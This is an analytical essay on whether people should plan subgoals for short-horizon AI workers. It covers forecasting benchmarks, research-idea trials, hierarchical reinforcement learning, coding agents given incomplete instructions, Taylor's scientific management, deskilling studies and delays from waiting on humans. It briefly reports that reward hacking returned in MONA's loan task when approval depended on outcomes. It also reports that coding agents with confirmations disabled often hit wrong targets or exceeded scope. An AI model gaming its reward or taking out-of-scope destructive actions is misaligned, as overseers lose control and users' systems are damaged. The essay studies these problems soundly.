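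Researchers elsewhere disagree about how close the machines are to matching the best human forecasters. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, disputed the result. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. It had not found language models equal to superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admitted that the sample was small. It also cited the professionals' large leads at Metaculus, but those leads no longer exist.

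Good Judgment's other objection, that Metaculus's tournament questions are all short-term, is stronger. The spring questions resolved between January and May, so they covered only weeks or months. Barak and Edelman wrote about strategies that take years, and they would expect machines to do well on shorter-term questions that are neither trivial nor unpredictable. Bots could therefore outperform the professionals next season without refuting the essay. That result would, however, weaken any use of the essay to defend human planning of ordinary projects, most of which also take weeks or months.

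A forecast is also only part of a plan. A good forecaster can estimate how many customers will download their order history if the shop offers it. A planner has to think of offering it, compare it with features nobody has proposed yet, and decide what the shop should aim to achieve. Forecasters' tournament scores don't measure these abilities, because the organisers supply the questions.

### Research

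Research projects test how well a machine chooses goals, because choosing a good question is much of the work. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford ran an early comparison for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). Specialists in language technology and a language model each produced research ideas, and other specialists rated them without knowing the source. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the specialists' and slightly less feasible.

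In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which blind reviewers then scored. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

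These experiments don't measure what current models can do, since the ideas came from a 2024 system. Judging plans after someone has carried them out is still the right method, because a plan that looks better on paper may turn out worse in practice. A company that compared human and machine planners by reading their proposals would have picked the wrong one here. The result also weakens the hope that people can easily recognise good advice about distant goals, since even expert reviewers misjudged the ideas in the first round.

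Current models still show some of this weakness. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests them on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A planner with that preference would be poor at noticing when to abandon a plan.

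The gap may not last. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% against Epoch's standard in November, while the leaders in October, including its predecessor Fable 5.1, averaged 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, that is a large gain within a month. Some of what looks like poor judgement may also reflect missing context, because Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation, whose employees know things about its habits and readers that a task description does not give a model.

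Mathematics offers an example of a person and a machine dividing the work. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

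Defenders of human planning can use that sentence to argue that a person set the direction for one of the most famous results in mathematics, but critics can reply that the person eventually could not keep up and the machine presumably chose its own next steps. I would not put much weight on either reading, because this is one participant's description of one success, and nobody repeated the project without Alpöge. Mathematics is also a favourable setting for a machine that plans alone. A computer can check every line of a proof, so a bad strategy fails without harming anyone, which is seldom true of a bad strategy for a company.

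### Results that would count against each side

Barak and Edelman's view would be hard to defend if machines beat the best people by a wide margin on questions about events several years away, and if the margin did not shrink as the horizon grew. The evidence against it would be stronger if firms run entirely by AI kept outperforming rivals that had the same AI engineers but a human executive. Both would take years to observe, since a five-year forecast made in 2026 can't be scored until 2031, and the score will show how well a 2026 model could plan.

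Their critics would have to concede part of the argument if bots kept improving at everything else but stayed level with professional forecasters season after season, or if bots outperformed them on questions about next month but never on questions about next year. The single flat season in summer 2026 is too short a period to count as evidence.

Projects lasting weeks or months can be tested without such a long wait. An organisation could have people and a current model each choose projects for the same AI workers, assign them at random, and have reviewers grade the finished work blind, as Si, Yang and Hashimoto did with human workers. If the model's projects still fell in the grades relative to the people's after execution, keeping a person as planner would sacrifice little at that scale, or even improve results. If the model's projects scored higher, keeping a person as planner would worsen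 results on every project, in addition to any delay from waiting for decisions.

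## What is lost when a worker sees only its own subgoal

A project can turn out badly even if the planner chooses sound subgoals and the workers complete every one. The formula p × qⁿ doesn't capture this, because in it each step is either done or not done. Many subgoals can be completed in several ways, and a worker that sees only its own subgoal has no reason to prefer the way that helps later steps. Departments in a company can likewise meet their own goals in ways that make each other's work harder.

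The online shop's query could return each price with tax included or list the tax separately. Both versions pass the developer's tests, and the first is simpler to write. But customers want the spreadsheet for their tax returns, so if the worker picks the first version, someone will have to rewrite the query.

### The nearest door

Hierarchical reinforcement learning offers an exact account of this loss. In these systems, a high-level policy (a rule for choosing actions) sets subgoals and low-level policies carry them out. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) distinguishes two standards for such a system. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest total reward of all the policies that the given subgoals allow. In a recursively optimal policy, each part does as well as it can on its own subgoal, given how the parts below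 it behave. A recursively optimal policy can earn less total reward than a hierarchically optimal one.

In Dietterich's example, a robot has to get from the left room to a goal in the right room, and it loses one point per move. Its first subgoal is to leave the left room, and its second is to reach the goal. The upper door brings it out two moves from the goal, and the lower door six. Suppose it starts five moves from the upper door and three from the lower one.

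| Door | Moves to leave the room | Moves from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Lower | 3 | 6 | 9 |

A worker whose subgoal is to leave the room takes the lower door, which gets it out in three moves instead of five. The next worker then follows the shortest path to the goal. Neither makes a mistake, but the trip takes nine moves instead of seven, or about 29% longer. In this maze, taking the lower door costs

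4 − (extra moves needed to reach the upper door)

The loss is greater if both exits are four moves away and the robot happens to pick the lower one. The trip then takes ten moves instead of six.

Nothing is lost when a subtask can end in only one state, such as leaving a room that has one door. Dietterich pointed out that earlier researchers had missed the problem because their subtasks were all of this kind. A planner can therefore check for subgoals that leave the worker a choice that affects later steps. Dietterich still aimed for recursive optimality, because it lets designers solve a subtask without knowing its context and reuse the solution elsewhere.

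### Recovering the lost moves

The planner could write a more specific finishing condition, such as "leave by the upper door". The trip then takes seven moves, and the worker's horizon stays just as short. But the planner has to work out beforehand which door is better and be able to express that choice. The robot planners that could only name subtasks often could not express such choices. At the shop, the developer would have to think of tax returns before writing the first subgoal.

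Finishing conditions are also easy to get wrong. Dietterich describes a natural one for the right-hand room, in which the subgoal ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. If the robot can also move west, a door is usually closer than the goal, so it goes back into the left room. It then follows the first subgoal and leaves again, moving back and forth between the rooms forever.

Alternatively, the planner can assign a value to each way of finishing, here −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower. A worker that counts these values along with its own moves will choose the better door from any starting point. The values needn't be exact. From the starting point in the table, any gap of more than two points between the two values is enough, though a gap of one would still send the worker through the lower door. The worker's task still ends at the door, because only the planner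 has to consider what comes after it. In MONA, the overseer's approval plays the same role as these values.

People rarely have such numbers for real work. The developer would have to decide how much extra effort a separate tax column is worth. Dietterich mentions an algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses and corrects them using how much effort the later subtasks turn out to take, but it has to solve the whole problem repeatedly and may save no time. Using it would also let later results affect the worker's reward, and hacking returned in MONA's loan task when approval depended on outcomes.

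Telling the worker the larger purpose takes the least effort, since the developer only has to add that customers need the file for their tax returns. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that designers using Dietterich's method can similarly make relevant facts, such as the destination, parameters of a subtask. A hierarchically optimal policy would then pick the exit that minimizes total travel.

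Knowing the destination doesn't help, however, if the worker is rewarded only for leaving the room quickly. Someone has to instruct or train it to choose an exit that suits the purpose, which means it now does a little of the planning. Its horizon stays short if a person judges that choice as soon as the worker stops, because it gains nothing from reaching the later goal. If the reward instead depends on how soon the robot reaches the goal, the worker has a long horizon again.

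### Unstated and unreachable subgoals

All these remedies depend on the planner knowing what to ask for. People tend to leave out whatever they think will happen anyway, and they can be wrong. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives the example of a tourist who asks a robot for a route to an art museum. The tourist also wants to see the city centre but doesn't say so, because they don't know about the metro and expect to walk through the centre on the way. The robot plans a metro trip that skips the centre.

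Tulli and colleagues' method starts from guesses about how the person pictures the task. For each guess, the robot finds the bottlenecks, the places every route to the goal would have to pass through if the guess were right. It treats these as possible unstated subgoals and checks which combinations it can reach on the way to the goal. If it can reach them all, it does so without asking. Otherwise it asks first whether the unreachable ones are necessary, then about any others it can't combine. The researchers prove that this order minimizes the expected cost of the questions.

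In simulated mazes of 64 squares, the robot asked 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for a robot that asked about every bottleneck. In a four-room layout of the same size, both averaged 3.2, so the method saved no questions. It also needed about five minutes of computation for each of these small simulations, so it is more useful as a rule for choosing questions than as something a company could run on a real project.

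The researchers also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked about everything and one that asked a single targeted question. Thirty-seven preferred the second. The preference was clear when the first robot asked 22 questions about a city tour, but was not statistically significant when it asked five about fetching coffee. The method assumes that people answer correctly, but participants chose the answers that matched the best execution only 68% of the time.

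A planner can also ask for something impossible. The developer might want orders grouped by account number, unaware that guest customers don't have one. A worker that silently drops the guest orders will return a tidy but incomplete table. If it asks whether the account number is necessary, the developer can learn about the guest orders and choose a better subgoal.

### Incomplete instructions to coding agents

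Software developers often give incomplete instructions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that 56% of first instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Users added requirements as they went along, and an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful additions from the project.

The researchers then built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the code, the records or test runs. A simulated user stated at most two of them. In one task, a checkout keeps timing out and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most timed-out payments actually went through, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice.

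Some agents had to treat the instruction as complete, which makes them a strict version of the worker that sees only its subgoal. Others could treat the same instruction as evidence, investigate the project and ask the user questions. A third group received the full specification. On the first attempt, the model Kimi K3 met 35% of the requirements when it had to treat the instruction as complete, 69% when it could investigate and ask questions, and 92% with the full specification. It met all five requirements in 3%, 22% and 75% of tasks, respectively.

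The other seven leading models showed the same pattern. Investigating raised the share of requirements they met by 16 to 34 percentage points, but their task completion rates were still 53 to 67 points lower than when everything was written down. These gaps are probably larger than in ordinary work, because Liu and colleagues designed the instructions to leave out most of what mattered. The gain from investigating is more useful to human planners. These agents still had a single bounded task, so a worker can learn more about the project without pursuing anything beyond its subgoal.

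Correcting the worker afterwards recovered only part of the loss. After a failed attempt, the simulated user described what went wrong, such as a double charge, and the agent could try again. The leading models fixed 45% of the reported problems on the next attempt, but 40% remained after two attempts. Most often, the models fixed the case the user described without finding the rule behind it.

Guessing is more dangerous when a worker can delete things. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, with all requests for confirmation turned off. Among the runs in which an agent acted, 56% to 68%, depending on the agent, affected a wrong target or went beyond the intended scope. When the instruction identified the target exactly, 68% of the actions were correct and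 stayed within bounds, compared with 9% when the target was described most vaguely. Vagueness about the action itself had a smaller effect, lowering that share from 51% to 29%. Agents were hardly more cautious when a mistake would have affected a live system.

The test used mostly small or older models, so current ones may well do better. But a planner who has time to specify only one detail should probably name the exact file, branch or server.

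### What clarifying questions recover

A worker can also ask about what is missing. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, inspected the files and questioned a simulated client, then wrote the software without further help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains coding and database tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions that the agent could ask about at any time. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes one or two pieces of information from office, coding and tool-use tasks.

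The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The last three rows count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, could ask | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software (Li and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| Freelance software (Li and colleagues) | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |
| Tool use (Pu and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 | 78 | 100 |
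| Database queries (Trinh and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0 | 39 | 91 |
| Coding (Trinh and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0 | 9 | 69 |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the loss in the first three rows, but much less in the last two. An agent had to resolve every gap to pass those tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 resolved only 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and 35% in the coding tasks. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) reported that earlier models struggled to tell complete coding instructions from incomplete ones, and newer models still stop asking too soon. In the freelance tasks, the nine models had obtained full details of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, on average, when they ended the conversation. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, solved 67% of the tasks.

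Missing information helps more when it arrives early in a task. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied it at fixed points. On tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, models succeeded 78% of the time if the answer came a tenth of the way through, close to the 80% they reached with complete instructions. If it came halfway, they succeeded 44% of the time, against 40% with no answer at all. These figures come from small samples, but Li and colleagues found something similar. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 49% of the freelance tasks when it asked all its questions before coding and 26% when it could keep asking while it worked.

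However, a worker can't know everything it needs to ask until it has looked at the project. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of a database task, it found 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. This is compatible with the result from the freelance tasks, because the agents there could read the files before they asked. A sensible routine would be to inspect the project, ask questions and only then start building.

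The simulated users in these experiments answered immediately, so the scores don't reflect how much the questions would burden a person. Pu and colleagues came closest to measuring that burden, by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about its user. When told that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to help, the model asked 266 questions across 300 runs, and its average progress through the tasks rose by 25.6 percentage points. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points, about two-thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the interruptions.

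## What separating planning from work cost in human organizations

Factories separated planning from work long before AI. The best-known advocate was Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who had risen from day labourer to foreman at the Midvale Steel Company. In most workshops then, each man decided how to do his job. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), Taylor proposed giving that planning to a separate department. Its staff would study each job with a stopwatch, collect what the workers knew and reduce it to rules. They would plan every man's work at least a day ahead and give him written instructions on what to do, how to do it and exactly how long to take. A man who finished the task correctly and on time would earn 30% to 100% more than his ordinary wage.

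Taylor thought that careful study would find better methods than the rules of thumb workers picked up from one another, and that nobody could do this study while also running a machine. He also wanted to end "soldiering", or deliberately working slowly. Men paid by the piece expected management to cut the rate if they produced more, leaving them to work harder for the same money, so they hid how fast the work could go. A department that had measured the job could set the pace itself. Taylor promised that this would nearly double the average output of each man and machine.

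### The pig-iron figures

Taylor's most famous example came from Bethlehem Steel, where labourers carried 92-pound bars of pig iron up a plank into railway cars. A gang of about 75 men had been loading 12½ long tons each per day, and Taylor calculated that a first-class man should load 47 or 48. His team started with one labourer, whom he called Schmidt. A man with a watch told Schmidt when to lift, walk and rest, and by half past five Schmidt had loaded 47½ tons. His pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85 a day. On these figures, the loader's wages per ton fell from 9.2 cents to 3.9, not counting the pay of the man with the watch.

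Even if every figure were right, the story would not show how much of the gain came from planning. Schmidt was also earning 60% more, and Taylor's team had picked him after watching the whole gang for several days. Only about one man in eight could keep up the pace. Taylor replied that none of the managers he had asked expected ordinary incentives to yield more than 18 to 25 tons, but the managers' estimates were guesses.

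The figures are also unreliable. Working almost entirely from primary sources, Wrege and Hodgetts (2000) concluded in *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations* that the anecdote was erroneous. According to Literary Hub's *How Middle Management Made the Modern World*, two of Taylor's associates had ten men they thought particularly fast load iron at top speed in March 1899, a pace that could then be extrapolated to a full day. A short burst is poor evidence for a pace Taylor said men could keep up for years. Schmidt was a real labourer, Henry Noll, but the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Scientific Management* calls Taylor's account of him partially fabricated.

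Taylor's defenders still have a good case where the same job recurs and someone can count the output. Loading 47½ tons a day takes about 1,156 trips up the plank, so saving one second per trip saves each man 19 minutes. *Huddler* (2016), a paper on organizing online workers, places jobs on a spectrum by how well people understand how to get the result. At one end is the assembly line, where employees who follow prescribed instructions reliably get the desired result. Structured workflows are less effective towards the other end, where work is more uncertain and its parts depend more on one another.

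### Knowledge that planners lack

Taylor knew how much the planners had to learn. As foreman at Midvale, he estimated that the men under him had ten times his knowledge and skill combined. He believed his staff could gather this knowledge and write it down. The records for an ordinary machine shop filled thousands of pages.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner cannot gather some of the knowledge that decisions require. He accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but people also need to know "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle today or which ship is about to sail half empty. These facts change quickly, and reports to a central planner have to lump together items that differ in ways that may matter for the decision. The planner must therefore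 leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

Hayek was writing about whole economies, whereas a software project is small enough for one person to inspect any part of it. The developer at the online shop found the split accounts by looking up one customer. But the developer could not have looked up every customer, and a summary of total orders would not have shown the split accounts.

The man on the spot has the opposite problem, because he doesn't know what the rest of the system needs. Hayek's answer was that prices can tell him. If a tin mine closes, manufacturers who use tin can see that it has become more expensive without having to know why. The values that a planner can put on the two doors in Dietterich's maze give a worker the same kind of information.

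### Workers who stop reporting problems

Planners also rely on workers to report problems, and workers may have good reason not to. When Taylor pressed the Midvale machinists to work faster, they broke their machines and blamed him for overstraining the equipment, until he stopped them with fines. The episode shows how badly communication can break down when workers expect management to use what it learns against them, though the planning department was not the cause, since the men were still working under the old piece rates.

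A car plant in Fremont, California, offers a test of whether standardized work requires separate planners. General Motors closed the plant in 1982 after years of absenteeism and poor quality. It reopened in 1984 as NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota, and most of its workers came from the old plant. In *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993), Paul Adler reported that NUMMI's jobs were as tightly standardized as anything Taylor had proposed, but that the workers designed them. Team members timed one another, looked for the safest and most efficient method, wrote it down and kept revising it. Any of them could pull a cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the line. By the end of 1986 the plant was more productive than any other GM plant, and absenteeism had fallen from over 20% to 3% or 4%.

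Toyota also changed the car, the supply system and the managers, and it offered much greater job security, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from letting workers write the procedures. Their involvement didn't prevent all harm, and safety regulators cited the plant over ergonomic problems during a model change in 1993. But NUMMI does show that the workers who follow detailed written procedures can also design them. Management still kept part of the planning, such as deciding which car to build.

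### Skill on the shop floor

Taylor promised that management would train each man to do the highest class of work he was capable of. Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that Taylor's system did the reverse. Once managers took over the thinking, they could divide a craft into simple tasks, hire lower-paid workers for each and leave nobody on the shop floor who understood the whole process. Braverman thought managers did this deliberately to gain control over workers. He relied mainly on managers' writings and the history of particular trades, so the book is better evidence of how workers can lose skills than of how often they do. NUMMI is a partial counterexample, because its workers learned to analyse jobs that engineers had previously analysed for them.

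### Plans that adapt slowly

If nothing unexpected happened, a planner could decide everything in advance and lose little. Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, and that even a highly mechanized factory depends on constant small adjustments. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (2021), with data on firms in the United States and ten OECD countries. In the industries that the 2008–09 recession hit hardest, firms that had already given plant managers more power outperformed more centralized firms. The advantage depended on the turbulence, and the researchers expected decentralization to be the wrong choice in many other settings. The study did not assign firms to either structure at random, and the plant managers were still planning work for the people on the floor.

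Online crowd work comes closer to the planning loop, because a client splits a project into small tasks and strangers complete them one at a time. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, followed 22 workers in six teams that used fixed workflows to build web projects. The workflows helped the teams coordinate, but often stopped them from changing the plan when it no longer fitted. 1cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, a page of notes on the research, describes workers who found better options but could not adopt them. Because each person could finish a step alone, the workflow also encouraged workers to focus on their own step instead of the finished product. These were case studies without a comparison group, so they show how a fixed plan can stop workers from adapting but don't measure how much worse it makes the result.

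### Which costs carry over to AI workers

An AI worker won't quit because its job is monotonous. It also has less reason to work slowly on purpose. The Midvale machinists held back because working faster would have lowered their pay later, and a short-horizon worker has no such concern about the future. The short horizon that supporters want for safety therefore also removes a problem that Taylor spent years fighting.

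The same restriction can still leave problems unreported. A NUMMI worker who pulled the cord might save trouble for someone further down the line, but an AI worker that pursues only its own subgoal has no reason to report a fault that will matter two subgoals later. The planner can make a report part of the finishing condition, such as a list of anything unexpected in the order records, but then has to read it.

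Local knowledge can also be lost when humans plan for AI workers, although people and machines now each hold part of it. In the checkout task that Liu and colleagues built, the key fact was in the payment logs, which only the agent was in a position to read. The developer knows what customers complain about and which promises the shop has made. Taylor, who wrote of pig-iron handlers with open contempt, assumed that the planner understood the science of the work and the labourer did not. A person directing a capable AI can't assume this, because the AI may know more about how to carry out the step. The AI can also write down in seconds everything it noticed, which no machinist could do, but it is hard for the person to find time to read it.

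Crowd work suggests that the quality of instructions will also continue to matter. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) compares crowd projects with sequences of language-model calls and finds that both require someone to divide complex work for fallible workers. About 30% of crowd workers' output was low quality, and small changes in the instructions changed their answers.

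Slow adaptation should be less of a problem in the planning loop than it was under Taylor, who fixed each task a day ahead, or in the crowd teams, whose whole sequence of steps was fixed. It becomes a problem again if the developer sets a subgoal so large that the AI discovers a false assumption halfway through and carries on. An instruction to stop when an assumption fails would help, much as the stop cord did at NUMMI.

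### The planner's own skill

In Braverman's account the workers lose their skill, but in the planning loop the planner may lose it, because the planner no longer does the work. Taylor noted that most foremen and superintendents of his day had been first-class workers at their trades. Many people who direct coding agents today also learned by writing code, but their successors may not.

The clearest experiment on learning is in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged about half marks and the others about two-thirds, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference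 too small to distinguish from chance.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how participants used the assistant. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. But participants chose their own approach, so the gap may partly reflect differences between them. The experiment also tested people on new material within minutes of learning it, so it can't show whether experienced developers forget what they already know. Anthropic, where the study was done, suggested that AI might speed up work people have mastered and slow the learning of new skills.

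A planner also needs to understand the particular product. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some worked with an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When they then had to add features without the agent, they did slightly better than the chatbot group, apparently because they started from better code. Once the researchers accounted for the quality of the first version, the agent group did worse.

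Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file still scored below the chatbot group's average. They answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically, but the groups had only seven and six students, and the file-by-file reviewers had also scored higher on a background test. The study may exaggerate the problem for human planners, because the researchers supplied the list of requirements and most students pasted it into their prompts, so these students neither planned the work nor did it. Someone who chose each subgoal would have to think about how the parts fit together, and might understand the code better.

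Other trials have found gains. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned a new topic with or without AI. Access to AI raised their test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, and the gain lasted at least a week, partly because students with AI spent less time writing and more time looking for information.

Experience may determine who benefits from using AI. David Autor and colleagues gave randomly chosen patent lawyers AI for three months, then tested everyone without it. The AI newsletter The Signal reports that the trial involved 133 lawyers at 11 firms, and that those who had used AI outscored the control group by an average of 0.32 standard deviations. Senior lawyers accounted for the advantage. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, adds that junior lawyers gained nothing on average because more of them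 did well but more also did badly. Autor and colleagues concluded that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If planning follows the same pattern, today's planners may be safe while the supply of good successors becomes less certain.

Yao's own study covers a much longer period, tracking 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not observe who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among users who had not reached the elite contests that ban AI, those who showed more of these signs after ChatGPT's release improved less, by about 18 rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Among users who had reached those contests, there was no significant relationship. These results are only suggestive, because people who practise differently may also differ in talent or motivation.

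Evidence that experts lose skills they already have is more limited. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the best-known case, a colonoscopy study, and the objections to it. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4%. But the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of performance did not fall significantly. The same review describes research finding that airline automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Human planners keep practising at least the second of these skills, because deciding what to do next is their job. Diagnostic skill is more at risk, and it is also where Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap.

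This evidence doesn't establish that AI is eroding skill across a whole profession. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, the experiments that can measure learning are small, and the vast records of AI use don't measure it. A company can still protect its planners' skills with fairly little extra time, by having them write some of the code themselves or ask the AI to explain its work. In the Trio experiment, developers who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes on average, compared with 19½ for those who delegated everything.

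## Time spent waiting for a human decision

When the AI at the online shop finishes the database query, the project stops until the developer gets out of a meeting. If the subgoals have to happen in order, each one adds its waiting time (w), attention time (h) and machine time (m), so a project with N subgoals takes

N × (w + h + m)

Suppose the download feature needs 40 subgoals. For each one, the AI works for 30 minutes, the finished work waits 10 minutes for the developer, and the developer spends 5 minutes checking it and specifying the next subgoal. The project takes 40 × 45 minutes, or 30 hours. An AI ten times as fast would need 3 minutes per subgoal and finish the project in 12 hours. If the AI took no time, the project would still take 10 hours, because waiting for the developer and the developer's own work take 15 minutes per subgoal.

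This is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented in 1967. If a fraction f of the total time goes to one part of a job, and that part becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The AI's work takes up 20 of the project's 30 hours, so an AI ten times as fast cuts the project to 12 hours, making it 2.5 times as fast. No AI can make it more than three times as fast. The person's delays matter more as the AI gets faster. Cutting each wait from 10 minutes to 2 saves 5 hours and 20 minutes with either AI, which is 18% of the 30-hour project but 44% of the 12-hour one.

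*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to AI-assisted work in general, treating the share of a task that needs fresh human judgement as the part AI can't speed up. It also notes that people can get around the limit by taking on more routine work in the same time instead of finishing a fixed project sooner. The law limits how soon the shop gets its download feature, but the developer could direct other workers during the 30 minutes.

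### Thinking speed and elapsed time

People read much more slowly than current models write. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words per minute. In the 5 minutes of attention time, the developer could read about 1,200 words and do nothing else. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists an output speed of 62 tokens per second for that model, which was released in September. A token, the unit in which language models produce text, is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so the model can write 1,200 words in about 26 seconds.

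Customers can also pay for more speed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the current model has a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at up to 750 tokens per second. At that speed, generating 1,200 words takes about two seconds.

Decisions themselves may take less time than these figures suggest. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) summarizes a survey by Zheng and Meister, who estimated that people process about 10 bits of task-relevant information per second in activities as different as typing and memory. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so at 10 bits per second a person could pick one of about a thousand equally likely subgoals in a second. Most of the developer's 5 minutes must therefore go to understanding the result,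 thinking of options and writing the specification.

Output speed is also a poor guide to how long a subgoal takes, because models differ in how much they write before they finish. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* calculates time per task by dividing a model's output tokens by its output speed. GPT-6 Luna, on its low setting, takes 0.6 minutes per task, while the top entry on the *LLM Leaderboard* takes 41.5. A strong model could therefore realistically take 30 minutes on hard work, not counting the time to run tests.

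Agents can spend longer running tests and other tools than generating text. For *TraceLab* (2026), Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Between receiving a request and finishing it, the agents spent about 60% of the time running tools and 40% generating text. If the same split applies to the 30 minutes in the example, a model that writes ten times as fast would shorten the project to about 23 hours, not 12. Even a model that generated text instantly would leave 22 hours unless the tools also became faster.

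Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of tool time. Some of that time may have been spent waiting for people. The logs record an agent's question to its user as a tool call, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that permission requests explain some of the longer delays around commands.

### How long finished work waits

The same logs record how long agents waited for the developer's next message. This gap combines waiting time and attention time, because the logs don't record when the developer started reading. The median gap was 1.4 minutes, but the mean was 46.7 minutes, and one gap in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes.

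A project's total duration depends more on the mean gap than on the median. Forty gaps of median length would total less than an hour, but forty of mean length would total 31 hours. A developer who usually replies within two minutes can still delay a project by days if a few gaps are very long.

Waiting for a person took up 92% of the sessions' elapsed time, or 64% if each gap is capped at an hour. The first figure exaggerates the delay, because developers left some sessions open overnight or for days, and someone who was away from one session may have been working in another. Even with the second figure, an agent and tools that took no time would make the sessions only about 1.6 times as fast. The developers were studying their own use of coding agents, so waits in other workplaces may differ.

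Long pauses can also raise the bill. AI providers temporarily store a conversation that a model has already processed. If the stored copy expires while the user is away, the model has to process the conversation again at a higher price. Zhu and colleagues estimate that avoiding this would have saved at most 12.8% of the total cost.

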